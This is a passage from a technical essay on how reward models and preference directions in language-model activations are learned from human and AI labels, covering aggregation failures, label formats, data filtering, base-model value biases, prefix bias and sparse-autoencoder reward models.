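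The Borda theorem assumes that the model can give any response any score. A fixed direction is more limited, because its scores must be a weighted sum of features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) showing that, in this linear case, Bradley–Terry training can rank response b above response a even if every annotator prefers a. It can also contradict the majority even when the majority's choices form a consistent ranking.

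The difference in means can fail in the same way. Suppose that in 90% of pairs the longer answer is the less correct one, and 60% of annotators choose it. In the other 10%, both answers are equally long and everyone picks the correct one. The average is

0.9 × (−0.2, 0.2) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (−0.08, 0.18)

The weight on correctness is negative, so when two answers are equally long, this direction scores the wrong one higher, even though the annotators unanimously prefer the correct one. Regression gets this case right, but the theorem means it fails in others.

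Later papers qualify these results. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that training does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that it respects both majorities and unanimous preferences. Such fixes are limited because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores can reproduce that cycle. The same paper cites a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that at least one such cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows.

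Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement instead of averaging it out. Their model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide when some people love the response and others hate it. When they tried this on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model detected the conflict without knowing which question each worker had answered. Penalising wide distributions made it much less likely to prefer jailbroken answers, which users obtain by tricking a model out of its safety training. A single preference direction can't represent this disagreement, because it gives the same score to a response that everyone finds mediocre and one that divides people.

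### Ratings, choices and strength of preference

Asking for ratings instead of choices might avoid the Pell Grant problem, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utilities recovers the average utility. But people would have to report their utilities on a common scale, and one person's 3 out of 4 may be another person's 4.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared the label formats. Annotators rated both responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt on five qualities, then had to choose one, with no ties allowed, and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people labelled most pairs. The researchers therefore had ratings, choices and preference strengths for the same prompts and responses.

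Preference labels and helpfulness ratings mostly agreed. The correlation between preference strength and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness ratings was 0.90. But when both responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so preference labels capture small differences that a five-point scale misses.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. They used the preference strength s (1, 2 or 3) in two ways. One subtracts s as a margin, which gives the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − s). The other multiplies the loss without a margin by s, which gives −s × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and has the same effect as repeating a pair s times.

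| Training labels | RewardBench score | Score when training starts from the helpfulness-ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Choices only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on choices from scratch are practically tied, and combining the formats helps a little. A score of around 92% on this many comparisons has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

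Preference strength affects a direction differently when used as a multiplier than when used as a margin. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the multiplier gives slight, ordinary and strong preferences relative weights of 1, 2 and 3. The margin gives them relative weights of only 1, 1.2 and 1.3, which may partly explain why it added nothing to plain choices. When applied to averaging, the multiplier changes the difference in means from E[z] to E[sz]. The Pell Grant still loses, because a three-point scale can't express a tenfold difference in benefit. If the poorer 20% of users answer "much better" and the other 80% answer "slightly better", their totals are 0.6 and 0.8.

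Label cleaning also affects the direction. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those differed widely. They also left out pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Agreement (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the excluded pairs surely contained responses of about equal quality, but others may have divided people by taste. A direction computed from the remaining pairs would reflect the comparisons on which people agree.

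Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered much more aggressively. They asked whether a dataset should mix strong and weak preferences or contain only consistently strong ones. HH-RLHF doesn't include usable preference strengths, so they trained a reward model on all the labels and measured the strength of each pair as the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a second reward model on them and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF's test data.

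| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, but filtered subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. Filtering also raised DPO's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Performance fell again when the filter became too strict. Lin and colleagues suggest that models trained on very consistent data learn a simplified preference.

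Their theoretical argument is less persuasive. They measure the error in the training loss when each pair has a single label instead of its true win probability, and find that it is smallest for strong, consistent preferences. But they calculate the error as if annotators always picked the more likely winner. The two losses are equal when averaged over the labels annotators might have given, so single labels add noise but no bias.

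The correctness-and-length example suggests that an overly strict filter can make the second model learn a confound more strongly, because the filter selects pairs that are easy for the first model, and the confound may be what makes them easy. In that example, the regression weights give a gap of 2.20 when the correct answer is longer and only 0.41 when it is shorter, so keeping the half with the larger gaps removes every pair in which the correct answer is shorter. The difference in means then turns from 31° to 45°, and regression can no longer correct it.

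### Using one direction to label data for another

Researchers can also use a direction to estimate how strong a preference is. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this for safety in *LEGEND*. They had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which could follow instructions but had no safety training, write harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. For the harmless answers, they used a template such as "I cannot answer that". Their safety direction is the average difference between the activations for the two answers at the last token, scaled to length 1.

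They then took ordinary human-labelled pairs, projected each pair difference onto this direction and sorted the pairs by projection into ten bins of equal size. Pairs in the lowest bin get a margin of 0.1 and those in the highest get a margin of 1. The margin enters the loss as it does in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If the direction ranks a pair opposite to its human label, the pair keeps that label and gets a small margin, so the direction can change the strength of a preference but can't reverse it.

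On two safety datasets, the margins raised reward models' accuracy by an average of 2.1 and 2.3 points. Margins from three additional reward models gave similar gains (1.9 and 2.6) but took three to twelve times as long to compute. With test sets of 662 and 1,000 pairs, a two-point gain for any single model could be due to chance. The gains are more believable taken together, because they occurred with reward models of several sizes and Feng and colleagues report a significant difference overall.

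Some of the improvement seems to come from the direction. When the researchers skipped the projection and used the raw activation differences, accuracy fell by 0.8, 4.0 and 1.3 points on three of the reward models. However, the results depend on which model supplies the activations. With a larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, two of four reward models did worse than they had without margins.

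The safety direction probably also captures whether an answer engages with the question, because all its harmless examples are stock refusals and all its harmful ones are real answers. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues observed that when the reward model picked from 32 or 64 answers written by a language model, it sometimes chose one that was harmless but unrelated to the question. If the templates made the direction favor irrelevant answers, the margins would pass that preference on to every direction learned from the new labels, creating a systematic error like the preference for length.

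### Are labels from AI different from human ones?

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model because it is cheaper. To measure how this changes the direction, a researcher would have people and a model label the same pairs and compare the directions computed from each set of labels, but the available evidence is less direct.

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 label 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, then sorted the pairs into fifths by the gap in reward between the two responses. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half the pairs, and it agreed with the human labels on 83%. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer every time for fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with the human labels less than half the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-4's task was also slightly different, since it judged helpfulness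 and harmlessness together, while each crowdworker had judged only one of them.

Switching to GPT-4's labels would barely change the direction if the disagreements in the bottom fifth are random, but could change it a lot if GPT-4 decides close calls by a consistent rule of its own, such as preferring lists. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases. The filter also keeps pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotators agree, and GPT-4 then judges the trained models, so part of the higher win rate, the study's main result, may come from a closer match to GPT-4's own preferences.

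Position bias is one known difference between human and AI labellers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings of a bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Those figures date from 2023 and may not hold for current models. If a researcher shuffles the order of the responses, a preference for one position acts like random error, which shortens the vector without changing its direction. If one position more often holds answers from a stronger model, which Wang and colleagues consider possible in their own data, that model's style influences the direction.

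How carefully labels are made may matter more than whether people or models make them. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reward models trained on UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4, and on HH-RLHF, labeled by crowdworkers, both performed close to chance at telling good answers from excellent ones. On the same test, models trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings scored over 80%, while otherwise similar models trained on three older datasets scored below 60%. The prompts and responses also differ between these datasets, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels.

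### Do annotators leave traces in the vectors?

If people's tastes differ, vectors computed from different people's labels should differ too. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked for such differences in PRISM. The thesis computes one shared direction for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 pairs. It then builds each user's personal vector by mixing four directions, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, in proportions that depend on the user. These proportions are based either on how toxic the user's poorly rated answers were or on a Bradley–Terry model with personal weights, fitted to PRISM choices.

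Diaconescu tested a vector by checking whether adding it raised the log-probability of a user's preferred response more than that of the other response. Chance accuracy on this test is 50%.

| Vector | Preferred response gained more |
|---|---|
| Shared direction | 54.3% |
| Personal, from fitted choices | 55.3% |
| Personal, from disliked answers | 59.9% |

With 197 records, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The gap between the shared direction and the better personal one is 5.6 points, which the thesis treats as within sampling error. The shared direction isn't clearly better than chance on this test either. The 59.9% is the highest value from a range of steering strengths, which inflates it. The fitted weights reached only 55.3%, even though they came from the complete PRISM history of 26,762 choices, apparently including the ones in the test.

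The results were clearer for text the steered model wrote itself, but only with the shared direction. Diaconescu measured how far the toxicity scores of the model's answers were from those of the responses people had preferred. At one steering strength, the shared direction reduced this distance by 24% on 100 prompts (p = 0.007), the only result that remained significant after correcting for the 13 configurations tested. It shows that a direction from PRISM can move a model towards the average annotator's preferred level of toxicity. It is still unclear whether the personal vectors contain anything specific to each user. A simple check would be to steer with another user's vector and see whether the results get worse.

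A small informal experiment, also on PRISM, compared annotators by country. Researchers used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy was trained on about 600 pairs from conversations on neutral subjects. The researchers then had the American and British copies answer 30 neutral prompts and measured 22 features of style in 290 answers.

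Three features differed reliably, all by small amounts. The American copy's text had more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British copy's text had more questions. A classifier using only style identified the copy correctly 52.7% of the time, with a spread of almost ten points between test runs. On survey questions about politics and society, no copy's answers were reliably closer to its own country's opinions than to other countries' opinions.

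The activations of the two copies were nearly identical through most of the model (a cosine similarity of 0.9999 at layer 18) and diverged somewhat at the last layer (0.974). The difference between their average activations at layer 18 still gave a direction that correlated with punctuation. Answers whose activations lay further towards the American end tended to contain fewer question marks (a correlation of −0.54).

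This could reflect national taste, but the evidence is weak. There was only one copy per country, and two copies trained on different samples of American pairs might differ just as much. With 22 features, about one would pass a 95% significance test by chance. The lack of any effect on opinions is equally hard to interpret, because 600 pairs and a very small model may be too little to reveal one.

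### Can two words replace the annotators?

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses no preference labels. The method starts from 800 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same question. It reads the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model has written anything. About 95% of the activation is the same for both prompts in a pair, and the difference serves as a reference direction for honesty.

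Clark then trains a small adapter rather than using a fixed vector. The adapter rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices, and its strength is set to +1 or −1. The two settings must shift the activations in opposite directions along the reference. Two further constraints keep the text fluent and ensure that the model's preference between answers moves in a consistent order from one setting to the other.

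The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, which look nothing like the training prompts. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the adapter changed the answer to 29.9% of the questions about honesty, and 1.9% moved in the wrong direction. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0%. Clark's overall score, which rewards correct changes and penalises wrong or irrelevant ones, was 31.2 for the adapter, 13.0 for a carefully written prompt and 4.5 for the simple one. An ordinary steering vector scored zero, but it changed no answers, so it may have been too weak.

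The adapter also changed the answers to 47.0% of the control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, where honesty should make no difference. The simple prompt changed 13.4% of them. The adapter changed more answers to control questions than to questions about honesty, so it has captured something broader than honesty, perhaps a general readiness to say yes. There were only 40 control questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. Results also vary with the random starting point. For friendliness, one of five other values that Clark tested, the score was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1.

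The method still depends on human judgement. Training can leave the adapter with either sign, so Clark needs a small validation set to find which one makes the model more honest. Someone also has to choose the two words, and the model learns their meanings from its training text. Training from a word pair removes disagreement between annotators, along with the information in that disagreement. In 145 of the dilemmas, honesty conflicts with another value, most often self-interest and sometimes loyalty or patience. A pair of words can move a model towards honesty, but finding out how much honesty people want when it conflicts with another value requires labels or some other record of their choices.

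## How does the choice of reward model change the direction?

A researcher without labels can get a direction from a reward model in two ways. They can download the model and use the weights w in its reward head, which are already a direction. They can also compute a new direction, using the reward model's scores in place of human labels or its activations in place of an ordinary language model's. Either way, the direction depends on the pairs used to train the reward model and on its base model.

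A reward model's head weights w don't show how much the preference pairs influenced the model, because training usually changes the whole network, including the activation φ. Even if a developer froze w at random values, training could still fit many of the labels by changing φ. The head weights of two models also can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because their coordinates don't correspond. Researchers can instead compare the scores that different reward models give to the same text.

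### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each prompt, they ranked one-word answers by each model's score. The words came from a list that psychologists sorted into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

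Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The negative prompts reversed this pattern. The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.40–0.43. If the rankings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Llama-based model would rank agency words higher for the positive prompts than a randomly chosen Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

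The ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model and from a Llama-based model both included more communion words than agency words on average, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based model. It averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based model averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The negative prompts help check whether the rankings reflect values, because a word that ranks high as both the best and the worst thing may just be likely in any answer. A second word list covered five moral themes. For care, the difference between the model families changed sign when the question changed from best to worst, as it should if it reflects values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the sign stayed the same, so the difference is weaker evidence that the families' values differ.

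Size could also explain some of the gap among the public models, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves. They ranked the words by how likely a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a three-billion-parameter Llama each were to give them as answers. The split appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

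They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. As in DPO, if one model is a reward-trained version of another, the reward for an answer is proportional to the log of its probability in the new model minus the log in the old one, plus a constant. On its own this difference exaggerates answers that neither model would give. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gains 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 60% gains only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

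½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the answer's probabilities in the first and second model. The two gains become about 0.000000003 and 0.63. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

In the comparison from the small Gemma to the small Llama, "Freedom" had the largest positive score as an answer to "greatest thing ever", and "Love" had the most negative score apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. These comparisons used only one prompt, but they make it unlikely that the split comes from the sizes of the public reward models.

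### How much preference data does it take to remove the difference?

Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. The models moved toward each other on the words whose scores changed most. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

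In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, the gap shrank as the data grew and closed at roughly 100,000 pairs. More pairs also meant more training steps, so these runs don't fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. But the Skywork gap had stopped narrowing long before training ended, which suggests that extra steps on the same pairs wouldn't have closed it.

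The gap between reward models built on different base models doesn't always close after 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. During training on Skywork, the gap seemed if anything to widen. Two public reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this may also preserve its biases.

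Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, which may have left more of the base model intact. They also measured scores for single words, not the angle between two vectors. Preference datasets contain mostly longer answers, so a one-word answer is an unusual input for a reward model. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but they call this evidence preliminary.

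The base model may matter most for unusual inputs. Suppose that in two base models, the two responses in every training pair differ by (1, 0), and that training gives both reward heads the weights (2, 0). In the first base model, the activation for "love" is (0.8, 0.1) and the activation for "freedom" is (0.3, 0.9), so they score 1.6 and 0.6. In the second, the activations are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9), so the scores are 0.6 and 1.6. The two reward models rank the words in opposite orders even though their training pairs and heads are identical. No training pair contradicts either ranking, because none compares anything like love with anything like freedom.

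The same reasoning applies to a head trained on frozen activations. Each training step adds a multiple of a pair difference z to w, so any part of w at right angles to all the pair differences keeps its starting value. The pairs can therefore correct what a reward model inherits only where they make a preference measurable.

### Why another study traced its bias to the data

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer, then checked whether the reward model preferred one version. An unbiased model should choose each version half the time.

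A seven-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on votes from Reddit's legal advice forum scored answers beginning with "I am a woman." above answers with no such statement in 98.8% of comparisons, and above answers beginning with "I am a man." in 90%. The statement could also outweigh the quality of the answer. The model normally matched the Reddit votes 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman."

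Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Before preference training, the models favoured different statements. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, they converged on favouring "I am a woman." over the other gender options and generally favoured "I am black." over the other statements about race. After training on HH-RLHF, they usually preferred no statement at all, and "I am black." tended to rank last. The same base models acquired different biases from different datasets, which is good evidence that the preference pairs determined the direction of the bias.

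Its size still depended on the base model, with the gender statements changing accuracy on the legal advice data by an average of 4 to 14 points. The comparison before and after training is also inexact, because Kumar and colleagues asked the untrained models which of two responses was better and read the probabilities of "1" and "2", whereas the reward models produced scores. Some of the variety among the untrained models could come from how each one handles that question.

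Both studies can be right, partly because they tested different features. People on Reddit describe themselves in their comments, so the votes might directly favour or disfavour such statements. In HH-RLHF the responses come from a machine, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding opening looks out of place there. In both datasets, the pairs probably contain more evidence about self-descriptions than about whether freedom is greater than love.

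The studies also used different standards for agreement. Kumar and colleagues looked at which option each model favoured, while Christian and colleagues looked at how strongly. If two reward models both favour communion words, but one does so more strongly, they agree by Kumar's standard but not by Christian's. The counts of top-scoring words fit this pattern. Running both tests on the same reward models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the features and how much from the measure, but neither study did this.

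Adding training pairs in which a feature varies independently of the label can reduce the bias. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen statements in front of the responses and kept the original labels, so the statements did not help predict the label. This substantially reduced the statements' effect on accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa.

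### What do the training pairs add?

To find out what a dataset contributes, a researcher can compare a reward model before and after training on it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, both built on a base model with 435 million parameters. One was trained on three datasets of summaries, web-based answers and responses to instructions. The other was trained on the same three datasets and HH-RLHF.

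GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset is supposed to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

score = constant for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The number β is the feature's "imprint", the change in score that goes with having the feature when the others stay the same. The constant keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result.

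Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both reward models' scores span 14 to 15 points, so the changes aren't just a matter of scale. Before HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless replies lower than otherwise similar harmful ones. A researcher who used that model's direction would have got the wrong sign on harmlessness, even though the model shares its name and base model with one that has the right sign.

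After training, the reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% before. The 26% includes pairs, 8% of the total, that the model had ranked correctly before training. Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", but much of it may be noise in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time where both versions of the model disagreed with it, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. These rates can only describe pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, and it found none in 73% of the dataset.

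The imprints also depend on how GPT-4 Turbo interprets each feature, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. A feature that isn't on the list of 19 can still affect the score, and if it tends to occur with harmlessness, the regression will attribute some of its effect to harmlessness.

### Many directions from one reward model

A user who cares mostly about humour may want a different direction computed from the same activations. Luo and colleagues looked for such directions by computing their PCA heads from about 550,000 preference pairs, drawn from datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They also trained one ordinary head on the same data for comparison. They tested the heads on five categories, including humour and storytelling.

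On a two-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the best of the top 100 PCA heads picked the more humorous response 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary head. On storytelling, the best PCA head scored 82.5% and the ordinary head 66.2%. On scientific rigour, the best PCA head only matched the ordinary head, at 88.1%. On a larger reward model built on Llama 3, the gain on humour was smaller, because the ordinary head already scored 89.3% and the best PCA head scored 95.2%.

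Choosing the best head on the test set inflates these results, as it did the earlier figure for user-friendliness. In a fairer test, the method used five labelled examples of a category to set the weights on 100 heads, as it would for a new user. Humour accuracy on the small Gemma model was then 97.5%, so the high figure for humour doesn't come only from choosing the best head on the test set.

The 100 heads were really 50 components and their negatives, so the weights, exp(−L) for an average loss of L on the user's examples, can reverse a component. Because log sigmoid(x) − log sigmoid(−x) = x, the losses of a component w and its negative differ by exactly w·m, where m is the difference in means of those examples. The combined weight on w is therefore proportional to

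exp(−L(w)) × (1 − exp(−w·m))

which always has the same sign as w·m. When scores are small, it is roughly proportional to w·m, and the weighted sum of the components is then roughly m itself, with anything outside the 50 components removed. So the user's five examples determine the direction, much as in ordinary averaging, and PCA mainly limits the space in which it can point.

The quality of the result depends on how well the frozen model separates the relevant qualities. Two of Luo and colleagues' three frozen models were already reward models, and the third was an ordinary nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy over the five categories. As a control, Luo and colleagues set weights on random heads. Where they report two kinds of random head, the table gives the better result.

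| Frozen model | Ordinary head | Random heads, five examples | PCA heads, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

On the small reward model, random heads account for more than two thirds of the gain over the ordinary head, so most of that gain comes from using examples of the category, which the ordinary head did not have. On the instruction-tuned model, random heads did much worse than the ordinary head, and PCA heads did only five points better. Earlier preference training seems to arrange activations so that even random directions capture useful differences, but a comparison of three models that also differ in size and family can't establish this.

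In their text, Luo and colleagues report that gains over the ordinary head on the instruction-tuned model are 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on the five categories. But those numbers match the comparison with random heads. Their results show gains of 9.4% and 6.7% over the ordinary head.

The use of reward-model activations may also explain why the first principal component scored as well as the trained head on RewardBench (73.5% against 73.3% on the small Gemma model), although PCA ignores the labels. A reward model has already learned to separate good responses from bad ones, so the largest differences between its activations probably lie near the direction of its reward head. PCA would then recover a preference that the reward model already had. Luo and colleagues take the result as support for their link between PCA and preference learning.

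### Scoring from named features

PCA heads have no names until someone tests them. The sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model, or SARM, scores responses from features that people can describe. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence. They then removed the later layers and put a linear head on the autoencoder's features, so that

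score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is the strength of one feature. All but a small share of the features are zero for any given response, so a reader can list the ones that contributed to its score. GPT-4o described each feature from passages that activated it. One that GPT-4o linked to harmful advice has a negative weight, and another about ethical considerations has a positive one.

The descriptions may oversimplify the features. One passage that activates the "ethical considerations" feature only invites the user to ask further questions, so the feature may partly reward a polite closing. Zhang and colleagues also froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers beneath it, which changes the activations it receives. The features may therefore no longer represent what they did in the original Llama, although the descriptions do apply to the final model because they were written after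 this training.

To test whether they could control the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. An ordinary reward head can't be edited as precisely, because each of its weights contributes to many qualities. The test shows that scores shifted, but not that the edited model ranks more safety pairs correctly.

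The 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 scored by a conventional Skywork reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features help in this design. Comparing SARM with a plain linear head on the same middle layer would be a better test of whether the design itself improves on an ordinary reward model.

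*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes something close to that test. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses existing sparse autoencoders. For each task, it selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. Each autoencoder feature has its own direction in activation space. The method measures how far a response's activation extends along each of the 256 directions, and a small network trained on about 1,000 labelled examples turns these measurements into a score. Because this network isn't linear, the score doesn't correspond to a single direction.

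The table shows its accuracy on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with different inputs.

| Input to the scoring network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Feature strengths from the autoencoder | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

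Random directions score within three points of the selected ones, much as random heads did in the experiments on reward models. A few hundred random projections preserve most of the distances between activations, so a trained scorer can still separate good responses from bad ones. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the selected features are the ones people care about. Named features have the advantage that people can inspect and edit them, and using them here loses almost no accuracy compared with the full activation.

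Liu and colleagues argue that the selected features also work better on text the model writes itself. They had the language model write pairs of good and bad answers, used each scorer to discard the pairs it ranked the wrong way round, and trained the language model on the rest with DPO. Filtering with the selected features gave accuracies of 79.9%, 60.4% and 65.2% on the three tasks, compared with 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% for filtering with full activations. The first two tasks have about 1,000 test examples each, so differences of around one point could easily be due to chance.

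### Scores or choices as the training signal?

When a reward model filters or labels pairs, its errors enter the direction learned from those pairs, and the form of the labels determines how much the errors grow. In the evenly mixed correctness-and-length example, a researcher might relabel the pairs with a reward model that has learned the exact regression weights, (1.30, 0.90). The correct answer then scores 2.20 higher when it is longer and 0.41 higher when it is shorter. If the researcher records only which response scores higher, the correct answer is preferred in every pair, and the difference in means becomes (1, 0), without the preference for length that put the direction from human labels at 31°.

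A modest error in the reward model can have the opposite effect. With weights of (0.90, 1.30), the longer answer wins every pair and the difference in means is (0, 1), at 90° to the correctness axis. People chose the correct answer 60% of the time when it was shorter, but always labeling the higher-scoring answer as preferred turns that 60% into 100% or 0%. Sampling each label with the probability the reward model predicts would avoid this, as would regressing the score gap on z, which returns the reward model's own weights.

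Reward scores also carry over any biases the reward model inherited from its base model. Human preference pairs avoid that source of bias, but each pair shows only which response someone preferred, and the pairs cover only the responses that people compared. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL both edit a model's activations as it writes, but RE-Control learns from reward scores and Pref-CTRL learns from preference pairs. Comparing them isolates the effect of the training signal only if the reward model was trained on the same pairs that Pref-CTRL uses. Otherwise, one method may do better because it had better data.

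Steering can also create a reward model from a few examples. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) turns each of up to 130 labelled examples into a question about whether a response meets some criterion. It then averages the activations of each attention head, a part of the model that combines information from different tokens, at the end of these questions. A search selects the heads that help most on labelled examples. To score a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads, asks the same question, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model's weights stay unchanged.

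On RewardBench, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.2% with this method. Using the probability of "Yes" without the inserted activations scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. Asking the model to judge the responses directly scored 72.0%, or 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt. The eight-example version is the fairest comparison, though the new method could use up to 130 examples. On the hardest chat questions, the new method did slightly worse than direct judging (57.1% against 58.6%).

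The method can also raise a model's average score while lowering its scores in most categories. On a benchmark with images and text, another seven-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 48.0% with direct judging and 53.8% with the method. Its safety score rose from 4.9% to 81.6%, but its scores fell in all six other categories, including coding (from 57.9% to 50.6%). The inserted activations seem to have corrected a specific failure on safety questions without making the model a better judge in general.

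## Do the directions capture substance or style, and how can that be checked and corrected?

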